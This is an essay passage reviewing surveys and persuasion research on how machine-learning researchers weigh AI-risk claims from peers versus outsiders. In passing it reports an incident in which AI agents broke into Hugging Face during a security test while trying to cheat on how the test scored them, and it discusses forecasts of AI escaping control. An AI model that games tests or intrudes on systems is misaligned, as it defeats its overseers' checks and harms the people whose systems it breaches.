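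The people who analysed Gates's interviews suggested that a fellow AI researcher might be the best person to talk to colleagues who think advanced AI is impossible. This is plausible, but Gates conducted every interview, so there was no peer interviewer for comparison. They also found that researchers who accepted the arguments were quite likely to think that advanced AI would arrive one day, which suggests that researchers' prior attitudes to the technology mattered regardless of who interviewed them.

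### What researchers liked to read

Later that year Gates and Collin Burns, then a doctoral student in ML, tested eight introductions to AI safety on 28 researchers chosen at random from authors at three leading ML conferences in 2021. The researchers rated the introductions from 1 to 7 on how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they found them. The table ranks the introductions, with a range where the ratings were too close to separate.

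| Piece | Author | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *More Is Different for AI* | Jacob Steinhardt, ML professor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (a talk) | Gates | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | Sam Bowman, language-processing researcher | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| *Frequent Arguments about Alignment* | John Schulman, co-founder of OpenAI | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
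| *Of Myths and Moonshine* | Stuart Russell, computer scientist | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| *Current Work in AI Alignment* (a talk) | Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 6–7 | not ranked | 4–7 |
| *Why Alignment Could Be Hard with Modern Deep Learning* | Ajeya Cotra, analyst at a grant-making foundation | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (a talk) | Joe Carlsmith, philosopher | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

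Gates concluded that researchers preferred pieces aimed at an ML audience, which tended to be written by ML researchers and to be more technical and less philosophical. The three lowest-ranked pieces were favourites among effective altruists, whose movement aims to do good by careful reasoning and in which worry about AI is common. In their comments, the researchers repeatedly criticised philosophical approaches and the emphasis on fear or existential risk. They asked to hear from AI researchers, and they wanted empirical evidence and "realistic" pieces instead of "speculative" ones.

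Only the request for AI researchers concerns who was speaking, and even that request is hard to interpret because author, style and content varied together. Steinhardt is an ML researcher who wrote for other ML researchers about how larger models come to behave in new ways. The posts that participants read contained little about catastrophe. Carlsmith is a philosopher who argued that AI systems seeking power could cause an existential catastrophe. Researchers may have preferred Steinhardt because of his profession, his prose or his much milder conclusion. One reader of the results remarked that an article that didn't mention AI risk could have ranked first.

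The exceptions don't support the author's identity as the explanation either. Gates, who is not an ML researcher, came second with a talk about what ML researchers think. Christiano was a peer, having helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, but he did no better than Cotra. The ranking seems to follow how speculative the pieces were more closely than who wrote them, though eight pieces and 28 raters are too few to settle it.

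But whether a reader finds a claim speculative may depend on who wrote it. A reader can dismiss a bold extrapolation from a stranger as science fiction but find it insightful from a colleague. Readers of the study suggested repeating it with the authors' names swapped. Gates agreed that status probably mattered but did not expect to have the money, time or access to researchers to run that version.

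The ratings also measure approval, which is different from persuasion. A researcher can enjoy a piece because it does not require her to change anything. Field's experts found Russell's excerpt the most convincing reading, yet it barely changed their beliefs.

### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

Identity-protective cognition requires a group to have a position and its members to know what it is. The best evidence on whether ML researchers had such a position is a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. From May to June 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked 327 active authors whether they agreed with a series of statements and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree.

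| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| AI could plausibly bring social change this century on the scale of the Industrial Revolution | 73% |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% |

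Some respondents objected that nuclear war was too high a threshold and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Others objected to the idea that AI systems make "decisions" at all. Women (46%) and people who considered themselves part of an under-represented minority (53%) were more likely to agree. Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups may be more pessimistic about managing future technology because they have experienced harm from existing technology.

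In 2022, NLP researchers' guesses about their colleagues' views on AGI were about right. The field was split, and they knew it, so a loyal member had no settled community position on AGI to defend. Smaller groups within the field, such as a laboratory or a circle of friends, may have had one.

On other subjects they misjudged one another badly, guessing that 47% of their colleagues thought scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in NLP, when only 17% did. They also greatly underestimated how many colleagues wanted the field to learn more from neighbouring disciplines. Michael and colleagues worry that young researchers may avoid topics they think are important because they wrongly believe the community doesn't value them. If ML researchers conform on AI risk, they may therefore be conforming to a consensus that doesn't exist.

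About 5% of the people eligible responded to the survey. Of these respondents, 58% were from the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association. Twitter was the most common way they had heard about the survey. Many of the field's arguments also took place there, so the respondents may have known more than their colleagues about who disagreed with whom.

### Months of argument

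In the same year the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, tested whether sustained argument could bring people closer to agreement on the largest risks to humanity. In its tournament, specialists in AI and other dangers spent months making forecasts alongside "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events. Participants explained their forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The typical AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). The typical superforecaster put it below 0.5%, and few people on either side changed their minds much.

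The institute followed up in 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group were all specialists and gave AI about a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave it 0.12%. The groups worked together to find the questions behind their disagreement, but neither moved substantially towards the other. Their long-run forecasts were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would have severe negative effects over the next thousand years.

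The two groups may have listened to each other and still disagreed, because they started so far apart. The odds at a probability of 20% are about 200 times the odds at 0.12%. If a sceptic gave the other side's case a likelihood ratio of 4, as in the example of the informed and honest speaker, Bayes' rule would move her only from 0.12% to 0.48%. She would have been persuaded as much as the researcher who went from 10% to 31%, but the change would be easy to miss.

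The tournament shows that people don't automatically defer to specialists on this question, even after hearing their arguments at length. It is weaker evidence about ML researchers, because the sceptics were mainly generalists and not all of the AI specialists train models. Many ML researchers also start much closer to the concerned side than the superforecasters did, so the same arguments could move them further.

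### Does scepticism come from not knowing the arguments?

Field's survey, which appeared in January 2025, tested whether experts who doubted AI risk claims were less familiar with the ideas behind them. Besides academics, the sample included 18 people in industry and 10 safety researchers. In the full sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. These views are compatible, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want colleagues to be concerned about it.

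Field found two clusters of opinion among experts. Some regarded future AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to agree that systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that others exaggerate the danger. The rest regarded it as more like an agent that could develop a drive for self-preservation without anyone intending it. Experts who knew the safety literature less well were more likely to hold the tool view. Among those who knew little about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 41% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the concept.

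Field infers that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement. If so, outsiders who know these ideas would have something to teach ML researchers. But the correlations were weak. The strongest was −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers. People who are already worried are also more likely to read the literature. The 10 safety researchers knew the terms and rejected the sceptical statements, so they alone would have produced part of the correlation.

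The fairer conclusion from the same data is that people learn about whatever their work and interests lead them to, and that both camps have gaps in their knowledge. Experts who knew more about Markov random fields, a fairly advanced ML topic, were more likely to say that AGI is too far away to worry about. By Field's reasoning, worry might therefore come from unfamiliarity with ML.

The experts' written comments resemble the criticisms that Gates and Burns collected. One respondent said of a reading, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another objected to extrapolating from a trend on a graph, and a third thought the most pressing danger was unethical corporations, not evil machines. The respondents were criticizing arguments and priorities, and their comments don't show that they would have accepted the same arguments from somebody else.

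### The largest surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals about the future of AI four times since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026, from answers given in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, gives the main figures. The last two columns show the year by which respondents together gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median chance they gave to future AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

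| Round | Respondents | Venues sampled | 50% chance of machines outdoing people | Median chance of extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 6 | 2042 | 10% |

Machine learning researchers probably became more concerned about AI risk between 2023 and 2024, though their median risk estimate doubled from 5% to 10%, which overstates the change. People answer such questions in round numbers, so the median tends to stay at 5% or jump to 10%. Across three wordings of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, just over the half needed for a median of 10%. In 2023, the share ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording.

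The mean in 2024 was 18%, well above the median, because about a quarter of respondents gave a chance of at least 25%. The mean therefore depends more on how worried the most worried researchers are than on the typical researcher's estimate.

Critics have also questioned who answers the surveys. Scientific American's article on the 2023 round was titled *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how sound the method is. Her team found that most groups of researchers responded to the 2023 round at similar rates. That makes differences between groups, such as countries or career stages, less of a concern, but people who find the subject silly may still be less likely to reply. About 10% of the 19,874 people invited in 2024 replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies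 were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts samples.

Researchers who give moderate estimates of catastrophic risk can still disagree about policy and worry more about other things. In the 2024 round, 72% wanted more research on AI safety. But 34% said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, and another 34% said slower. When asked about the next thirty years, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make it easier to spread false information, while 46% were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also reports a separate study that let more than 4,000 AI researchers name any concern, and only 3% named existential risk as their main one.

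The typical researcher, then, gives extinction some probability when asked, but it is seldom the first thing that comes to mind. A speaker who argues that the chance is above zero is usually telling researchers something they already accept. The disagreement is about how large the chance is and whether it should change anyone's work.

### The autumn of 2026

After a summer of alarming news, the technology publication Cybernews ran a smaller online survey of 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, 30% thought it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% thought it somewhat plausible, and 8% thought it not at all plausible. Nearly 40% wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026),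 in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describing the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping.

Comparing these figures with the 34% who preferred a slower pace in December 2024 does not show whether that share has increased, or by how much. The questions differed, a sample of 103 has a margin of error of about 10 points, and Cybernews accepted people who had only contributed to preprints, which are not peer reviewed.

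Comparing surveys on the benefits of AI can be misleading. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 AI practitioners in 2025 and found that only 33% took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. In a later Cybernews survey, 48.5% expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long term. It is more likely that the two surveys reached different people than that researchers became more hopeful during the months when warnings grew loudest. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media and industry contacts, and most of their respondents were European.

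Broad panels of experts don't settle the matter either. IDM reports that a group at MIT consulted 272 people from 37 countries in late 2025. The participants rated risks anonymously, read each other's reasoning and revised their answers over three rounds. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But losses of more than 100 billion US dollars counted as a catastrophe, and the panel included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers.

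### Peers who spoke out

The most visible change since 2022 is in who makes the claims. Many researchers had associated them with philosophers and online forums, but in 2023 two of the most famous people in ML, Hinton and Bengio, publicly warned about AI risk. Hinton left Google in May so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI, and later that month he and Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on AI risk. That autumn, they and other prominent computer scientists published a paper on managing extreme risks.

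More insiders came forward in 2026. Employees of AI companies published an open letter in July, and in September Hinton and Bengio published another paper with laboratory scientists. When the BBC asked Hinton about a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, he said it did not seem an unreasonable estimate, and added that nobody knows how to estimate it. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him alongside Bengio, Coxon, Yudkowsky and others. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

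Palisade Research, a non-profit that campaigns about AI risk, released filmed interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes them. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

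Palisade acknowledges that its twelve interviewees are not representative. It found them through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams are over-represented. The interviews show that some respected insiders hold these views, but not how common the views are. Their effect on other researchers is unknown, since nobody measured what ML researchers thought before and after watching.

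### Peers who disagreed

Other ML researchers of similar standing rejected the claims, often for reasons unrelated to who was making them. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio. Field cites him as putting the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at effectively zero. In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so a machine would lack it unless somebody built it in. In 2024 LeCun said it was too early to worry about controlling superhuman systems when nobody had a design for a system smarter than a house cat.

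In 2015, Ng compared the fear of hostile AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Like LeCun's remark about cats, this is an argument about timing. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to the view of intelligence behind many of the scenarios. She doubted that a system could be clever enough to outwit humanity but lack the common sense to stop pursuing a badly worded goal before it caused disaster. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI's effects will spread only as fast as organisations can adopt it, which leaves time to respond. They also say that estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy.

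Events have weakened the arguments about timing most, since the typical forecast for machines that outdo people at every task moved 17 years closer between 2022 and 2024. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in breaking into the company Hugging Face during a security test. According to SMARTmania, the investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them and to cheat on it. The agents did harm on the way to another goal without an evolved drive, since nobody had built in an urge to break into companies. But cheating on a test is very different from seeking power over people, and the episode has no bearing on Narayanan and Kapoor's point about adoption or on whether anyone can estimate the chance of extinction.

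The three Turing laureates disagree, which limits how much famous peers could have helped either side persuade researchers. A researcher who defers to the field's most distinguished members finds them split two to one, and she can easily side with whoever she already agrees with, as Kahan's participants did. She might equally have good technical reasons for preferring LeCun's argument.

### Did the messengers change anyone's mind?

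If peers persuade better than outsiders, one might expect researchers' opinions to have shifted after Hinton and Bengio signed the May 2023 statement on AI risk. Two AI Impacts surveys allow a rough check. AI Impacts asked mostly identical questions in 2022 and October 2023, fourteen months apart, a period it calls "eventful". The median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5% both times, while the expected arrival of machines that outperform people moved 12 years closer.

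This is weak evidence against a large, immediate effect of famous messengers, because AI Impacts went from sampling two venues to six, which changed who answered, and because the median can hide a lot of movement on either side of 5%. The effect may also have been slow. Hinton won a Nobel Prize in October 2024 and used the attention to repeat his warning, two months before the survey in which the median reached 10%.

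But AI systems had also improved. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and models kept improving throughout 2024. Researchers who used them had reason to expect powerful AI sooner and to take warnings about it more seriously, whether or not they had heard of Hinton's. The population of researchers also changed. People who entered the field after ChatGPT may have arrived with different views, which could raise the average without anyone changing their mind.

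The people who warned about AI risk were also responding to advances in AI. Bengio has said that capabilities arrived faster than he expected, and that what he had thought would take decades or centuries might take only a few years. If the same advances persuaded Bengio to speak and his colleagues to worry, public warnings and the concern measured in surveys would increase together even if no colleague had listened to him. Coxon's resignation has the same problem as evidence of influence, since he left because of what he had seen the companies building.

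In 2026 these causes became even harder to separate. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report on an analysis by the news agency, says that for most of the previous two years the people who predict catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument. Then, within about two months, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, other developers admitted similar incidents, OpenAI released a more powerful model, Coxon resigned and Amodei called for a slowdown. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) also covered the break-in alongside the warnings by Coxon and Hubinger. The Cybernews survey followed within a month, so its respondents had been exposed to all of these events.

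Gates's 2022 interviews with researchers suggest that new evidence might matter most. Some of those who didn't want to work on alignment said they would need to see examples of the problem in current systems. By 2026 such examples existed. If those researchers are now more worried, the most likely reason is that they got the evidence they asked for, which would have appeared even if no famous researchers had changed their minds.

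A researcher could still see a break-in by AI agents as an early sign of systems that escape control or as an ordinary failure to secure a test, and her view may depend on who explains it to her. Asking her afterwards wouldn't settle whether it did, because she may sincerely believe that the agents' actions changed her mind when a trusted colleague's account of them did.

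## What does the research predict about outsiders and peers?

Predictions about how ML researchers would react to the same AI risk claim from different people are all inferences from experiments on students, voters, economists and other professionals. Those experiments support four accounts of why the speaker matters. Researchers may use a speaker's reputation as a cue when they can't or won't work through the arguments. They may treat testimony as evidence, judging how likely this speaker would be to make the claim if it were false. They may protect their identity by crediting whatever supports their group's position. Or they may resent criticism more when it comes from outside the field.

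The table shows how well each of the four speakers should be received when a researcher first hears them call the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. All the entries are inferences.

| Account | Philosopher | ML professor with no history of advocacy | Head of an AI company | Long-standing advocate who publishes in ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility as a cue | Poorly: not an expert | Best: expert, with no obvious motive | Fairly: informed, but has something to sell | Fairly: expert, but committed |
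| Testimony as evidence | Poorly on how systems learn, better on whether the argument is valid | Best: nobody expected the warning | Well if the warning costs him, poorly if it helps him sell | Poorly: he would have said it anyway |
| Identity protection | Poorly if researchers see AI risk as an outside cause | Best, but he may lose standing with sceptics | Depends on whose side they think he is on | Well with those who share the cause, poorly with others |
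| Sensitivity to criticism | Poorly if they hear an accusation | Best: he seems to mean well | Poorly if they doubt his motives | Well while they count him as a colleague |

Every account predicts that the professor will do better than the philosopher, so the safest inference is that a peer gains more agreement than an outsider on first hearing. That the accounts agree adds little support, since each one explains why people react differently to the same words. The better evidence is that the source's name affected economists' and reviewers' judgements within their own fields.

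The professor's advantage is least secure if researchers are protecting their identity. In Kahan's experiment, members of the public rated a well-qualified scientist's expertise by the position he took. A researcher whose group scorns AI risk might likewise decide that a professor who takes it seriously isn't much of an expert.

It is harder to predict how researchers will receive the company head's warning. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001), in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, examined the earlier finding that people trust a speaker who takes an unexpected position and so check his arguments less closely. They concluded that this applies only when the position goes against the speaker's own interest. A researcher who thinks a company head is risking his business by warning about it may therefore accept a weak argument from him, while one who thinks fear is good for business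 won't trust him. The professor's warning is worse for his field than for him, so by the same inference his colleagues would still check his reasoning.

### What each account assumes about ML researchers

Credibility works as a cue when researchers can't settle a question from the arguments. That is a reasonable assumption about extinction, since most of Field's experts barely knew the idea of instrumental convergence and the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award disagree, but a poor one about how training works, which ML researchers study for a living.

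To treat testimony as evidence and get the right answer, researchers need fairly accurate ideas of who knows what and who would make the same claim whether or not it were true. There is little evidence that they have them. The students tested by Hahn and colleagues combined sources and evidence roughly as they should, but readers in van Antwerpen and colleagues' study gave little weight to financial stakes. Nobody has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophes. Researchers might reason correctly but start from badly wrong estimates of whom to trust.

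The least supported of the four premises is that some position on AI risk marks a person as a member of the field, which identity protection requires. NLP researchers knew in 2022 that they were divided about AGI, and by December 2024 the median researcher surveyed by AI Impacts put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. A laboratory or a circle of friends may still have such a position, sceptical or not. On a team where everyone is worried, identity protection would make people too quick to believe a warning.

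Sensitivity to criticism matters if researchers hear the claim as an accusation against a group they belong to. Many experiments have found this effect, but whether an AI risk claim triggers it must depend on whether the wording accuses anyone, as Coxon's did and the Center for AI Safety's sentence doesn't. A university researcher may not identify with AI companies at all, and may enjoy hearing an outsider attack them.

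### Where the accounts conflict

All four accounts favour the peer at first, but they have different implications for what happens next. These implications are also inferences, and in several cells the original theorists made no explicit prediction.

| Question | Credibility as a cue | Testimony as evidence | Identity protection | Sensitivity to criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a strong technical argument close the gap? | Yes, if the evidence is clear | Yes, once the researcher has checked it | Not while the conclusion threatens the group | No |
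| Does the gap fade within weeks? | Yes, unless something recalls the speaker | Only if she forgets why she discounted him | No | Probably not |
| Are the most skilled researchers the most resistant? | No | No, they can check more for themselves | Yes, in Kahan's version | No clear prediction |
| Does an outsider's criticism still change behaviour? | Less than a peer's | As much as its evidence warrants | Only if changing is safe | Possibly, to repair the group's image |
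| Does a peer keep credibility after becoming an advocate? | As an expert, yes, but trust may fall | Yes, but each repetition adds little | Only among those who agree | Until colleagues stop counting him as one of them |

Good arguments persuaded the students who might have to sit a new exam, but Esposo and colleagues found that they did not help outside critics, probably because those critics were attacking the audience's group. If so, a philosopher can make up for much of the disadvantage of being an outsider with a sound argument about how a system will behave, but not with an equally sound argument that the field is reckless.

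There is some evidence that the gap fades, but probably not by much for machine learning researchers. Among knowledgeable people with a prior attitude, Kumkale and colleagues found that the credible source's advantage fell from 0.24 standard deviations to 0.16 in the weeks after the message. It fell much more steeply among people with no prior attitude and little knowledge. Hiew and Hornsey found no reliable decline in people's resistance to outside critics after three or four weeks.

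A famous peer may gain influence with time. *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* (Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento, 2016) describes a sleeper effect in which weak arguments from credible speakers become more persuasive over time. The paper attributes this to people focusing on the speaker instead of the arguments and later reconstructing their opinion mainly from who was speaking. A researcher who half-listened to Hinton make a weak argument might therefore be more worried a month later, while a careful listener would remember that the argument was weak. News coverage also keeps repeating the names of the best-known speakers on both sides, which should slow any fading of their influence.

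The largest direct test of Kahan's idea that skill makes people more biased went against him, finding that numerate people were no more biased than others. Economics PhD students did react to names more than undergraduates did, but someone who has learned a field's reputations and relies on them heavily may still accept an unwelcome conclusion from a respected colleague. Senior ML researchers most likely care as much about names as junior ones do and aren't especially hard to persuade.

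An outsider's criticism may provoke retaliation as well as fail to change what people do. Thürmer and McCrea (2018), in *Beyond motivated reasoning*, ran five experiments with 787 people in total. Group members gave up money to punish outsiders for critical comments, excluded them from a pool of research participants, and rejected their offers in a bargaining game in which a refusal leaves both sides with nothing. ML researchers might similarly decline to review an outside critic's work or collaborate with the critic, even when doing so would benefit them.

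Rösler and colleagues (2021) suggest that criticising a group's past behaviour as incompetent rather than immoral might make its members less defensive and more willing to change, even when the critic is an outsider. An ML researcher may therefore be more open to hearing that her tests don't detect deception than that she is wrong to build the system. This inference is one of the weaker ones because the evidence that outside criticism changes behaviour at all is mixed.

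Whether a peer stays credible as an advocate probably depends on the audience. In *When research is me-search*, laypeople judged Dr Lohr, a scientist who was or wasn't personally affected by the research topic. Readers with favourable attitudes to veganism expected Dr Lohr's findings to be more credible when the topic was personal, by a standardised effect of 0.18. Readers with unfavourable attitudes expected them to be less credible, by 0.32. Over the whole sample, the two reactions roughly cancelled out. By analogy, a professor who joins a campaign against AI risk would become more credible to colleagues who already worry about it and less credible to the unworried colleagues the campaign needs to persuade.

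The professor's audience may also matter. Hornsey reports in *Keeping it in-house* that people thought outsiders were a less appropriate audience than fellow members for a member's criticism of the group. A professor who warns about AI risk at an ML conference may therefore keep more goodwill than one who does so on television. But the professor on television may be trying to reach legislators, and may think that worth the lost goodwill.

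Even a researcher who never doubts the professor's honesty will learn less from him over time. His first warning was a surprise and might deserve a likelihood ratio of 10. Once he has taken that position, he will probably repeat it whether or not it is true, so his fiftieth warning has a ratio close to 1 unless he has found new evidence. The first warning keeps its influence, but colleagues who first hear of him as a campaigner may never credit him with having changed his mind.

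### A claim she can test and a forecast she can't

Suppose an ML researcher hears that a model rewarded for passing tests will learn to cheat on them when cheating is easier than doing the task. She gives the claim a 10% chance. She assigns a likelihood ratio of 4 to the professor's word, the figure for an informed speaker, and 1.2 to the philosopher's, the figure for a speaker who can barely tell whether the claim is true. She can then test the claim by training a small model. If the experiment would support the claim 95% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when it is false, a supporting result has a likelihood ratio of 19.

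She also gives a 10% chance to a forecast that advanced AI will escape human control within thirty years, and she trusts the two speakers to the same extent on this. No experiment can settle the forecast. She knows about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but thinks such an incident was only 1.5 times as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong. All the probabilities are invented to show the pattern.

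| What she has to go on | Professor | Philosopher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker's word alone | 31% | 12% | 19 points |
| Testable claim: one experiment supports it | 89% | 72% | 18 points |
| Testable claim: a second, independent experiment supports it | 99% | 98% | 1 point |
| Forecast: the break-in, whoever describes it | 40% | 17% | 23 points |
| Forecast: the break-in, as the speaker describes it | 57% | 12% | 45 points |

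One successful experiment barely narrows the gap, because the result could be a fluke and she still gives some weight to who made the claim. After a second success, the speaker hardly matters. A single failed experiment would also bring the two figures together, leaving her estimate at about 2% if she had heard the claim from the professor and 1% if she had heard it from the philosopher.

The evidence for the forecast is too weak to make the speaker's credibility irrelevant, and in this example it slightly widens the gap. The last row shows what could happen if the speaker also influences how she interprets the evidence. In the answering-machine experiment in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994), careful readers judged mixed evidence more favorably when it came from a respected source. Suppose the professor persuades her that the break-in is three times as likely if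 the forecast is right as if it is wrong, but she treats the break-in as irrelevant when the philosopher brings it up. She will have counted the professor's credibility twice, unless he pointed out something about the incident that she could verify.

I infer that a speaker's identity is likely to influence ML researchers more on forecasts of catastrophe than on claims about current models. This is partly reasonable, because they have less other evidence for judging forecasts. But the professor's advantage comes from knowing how to train networks, which answers only part of the question about losing control, so his expertise justifies less influence on these forecasts than on claims about current models. If she gave his forecast a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 4, the gap on the speakers' word alone would be 6 points instead of 19.

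Outsiders could benefit from breaking a forecast into parts. A philosopher who predicts that future systems will deceive their makers could start by predicting what a current model will do under specified conditions, which a machine learning researcher can test. If the prediction is right, the researcher has evidence about the claim and a reason to think better of the philosopher. She will still have to decide how far the result applies to future models, an inference that Gates's interviewees and Field's respondents often rejected.

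### Researchers with and without a view

A speaker's credibility should matter more to a researcher who has no opinion on AI risk than to one who does. Among people with no prior attitude but plenty of knowledge, Kumkale and colleagues found that credible speakers had an advantage of 0.46 standard deviations at first and 0.29 later. Among people with little knowledge, the initial advantage was 0.75. A new PhD student in ML may be closer to this second group if she knows how to train a model but has never heard the arguments about what a powerful one might do. The first speaker she hears could then influence her a lot, though much of the effect would be temporary. Few researchers can still be in this position after the news of 2026.

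For a researcher with a settled view, the best estimate is the 0.24 that Kumkale and colleagues found for knowledgeable people with a prior attitude. But how confident the researcher is in that view may also matter. In *Attitude confidence and source credibility in information foraging with social tags*, people read blog posts about how well treatments work. Only those who had been confident in their earlier opinion kept it, and the credibility of the sources made no difference to their ratings. A hesitant sceptic may therefore be open to a good argument from either the philosopher or the professor, while a confident one resists both.

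A researcher with settled views can also seem to ignore who is speaking when she doesn't. Like the sceptics in the forecasting tournament, she may start from such a low probability that the change is easy to miss. If she starts at 1%, the same likelihood ratios as before make her estimate only about 3 percentage points higher after hearing the professor than after hearing the philosopher, compared with 25 points for someone who starts at 50%. On a five-point agreement scale, she might answer "strongly disagree" both times.

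### How large is the gap likely to be?

The nearest analogue is Javdani and Chang's survey of economists, in which attributing a statement to a less mainstream name reduced agreement by 0.22 standard deviations. That is close to the 0.24 for knowledgeable people with prior opinions, though the two experiments were very different. A reasonable guess is that ML researchers would agree with a one-sentence AI risk claim about a quarter of a standard deviation more when it comes from a peer. If 60% agreed when the professor made the claim, about 50% would agree when the philosopher did. A difference as small as a tenth of a standard deviation (56% agreeing with the philosopher) or as large as half of one (40%) would be unsurprising. This range is a judgement, not a statistical margin of error.

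The guess may be too high for several reasons. Javdani and Chang chose authors and publication titles to emphasise differences in outlook, and gave readers a statement without any argument. Kumkale and colleagues excluded experiments in which participants hadn't noticed the difference in credibility, which people often miss in ordinary life. By 2026 ML researchers had already heard the claim from Hinton and Bengio, so a philosopher who repeats it may benefit from some of their credibility.

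People can also trust a claim because of where it appears. *Does source credibility matter for point-of-decision prompts* describes a field study of notices encouraging students in a university residence to use the stairs. It made no difference whether the notice cited a medical journal and a doctor, or Facebook and a student. One explanation the researchers offer is that the students trusted any notice the residence office had approved. If so, ML researchers would probably discount a philosopher's paper less at a leading ML conference than on his own website.

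The guess may also be too low. The less mainstream authors were mostly prominent academics, and an unknown philosopher has less standing among ML researchers than Piketty has among economists. Javdani and Chang point out that participants who spotted a false name would have judged the statement by its real author or become suspicious, and either would have reduced the measured effect. Among the statements where a less mainstream name lowered agreement, the drop also varied from about a tenth of a standard deviation to about half. It was largest for the statement that most strongly criticised mainstream economics and its methods, so an AI risk claim that blames the field may produce a gap closer to half a standard deviation.

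How people respond to a claim may depend as much on their profession as on the claim itself. The reduction was 0.44 among economists in Ireland and almost zero among those in Austria and Brazil, although these groups were small. If economists differ this much from one another, ML researchers could easily differ from economists. They could differ much more if opinions about AI risk became a test of loyalty, since the students in Cohen's study changed their ratings of a welfare scheme by more than two standard deviations depending on which party supported it.

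## What can the research not say, and what study could?

The estimated effect of a peer's name, about a quarter of a standard deviation, comes from people who aren't ML researchers, and the theories behind it rest on assumptions that may not fit ML researchers. Kahan's groups are cultural and political, and sharing a group's opinions marks someone as a member among family, friends and neighbours, whereas a profession covers less of a person's life. Surveys also suggest that ML researchers have no settled position to defend, and scientists can win admiration by proving their colleagues wrong.

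A small professional group can still have more power over its members than a political one. In Kahan's account, a voter who breaks with her group risks her friends' goodwill. A doctoral student whose supervisor thinks AI risk is silly risks a reference letter by taking it seriously, and a safety researcher who comes to doubt the danger may risk her job. Identity protection could therefore be strong within particular laboratories but not show up in a survey of the whole field, because loyal members of sceptical and worried laboratories would err in opposite directions.

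### Who took part, and what they read

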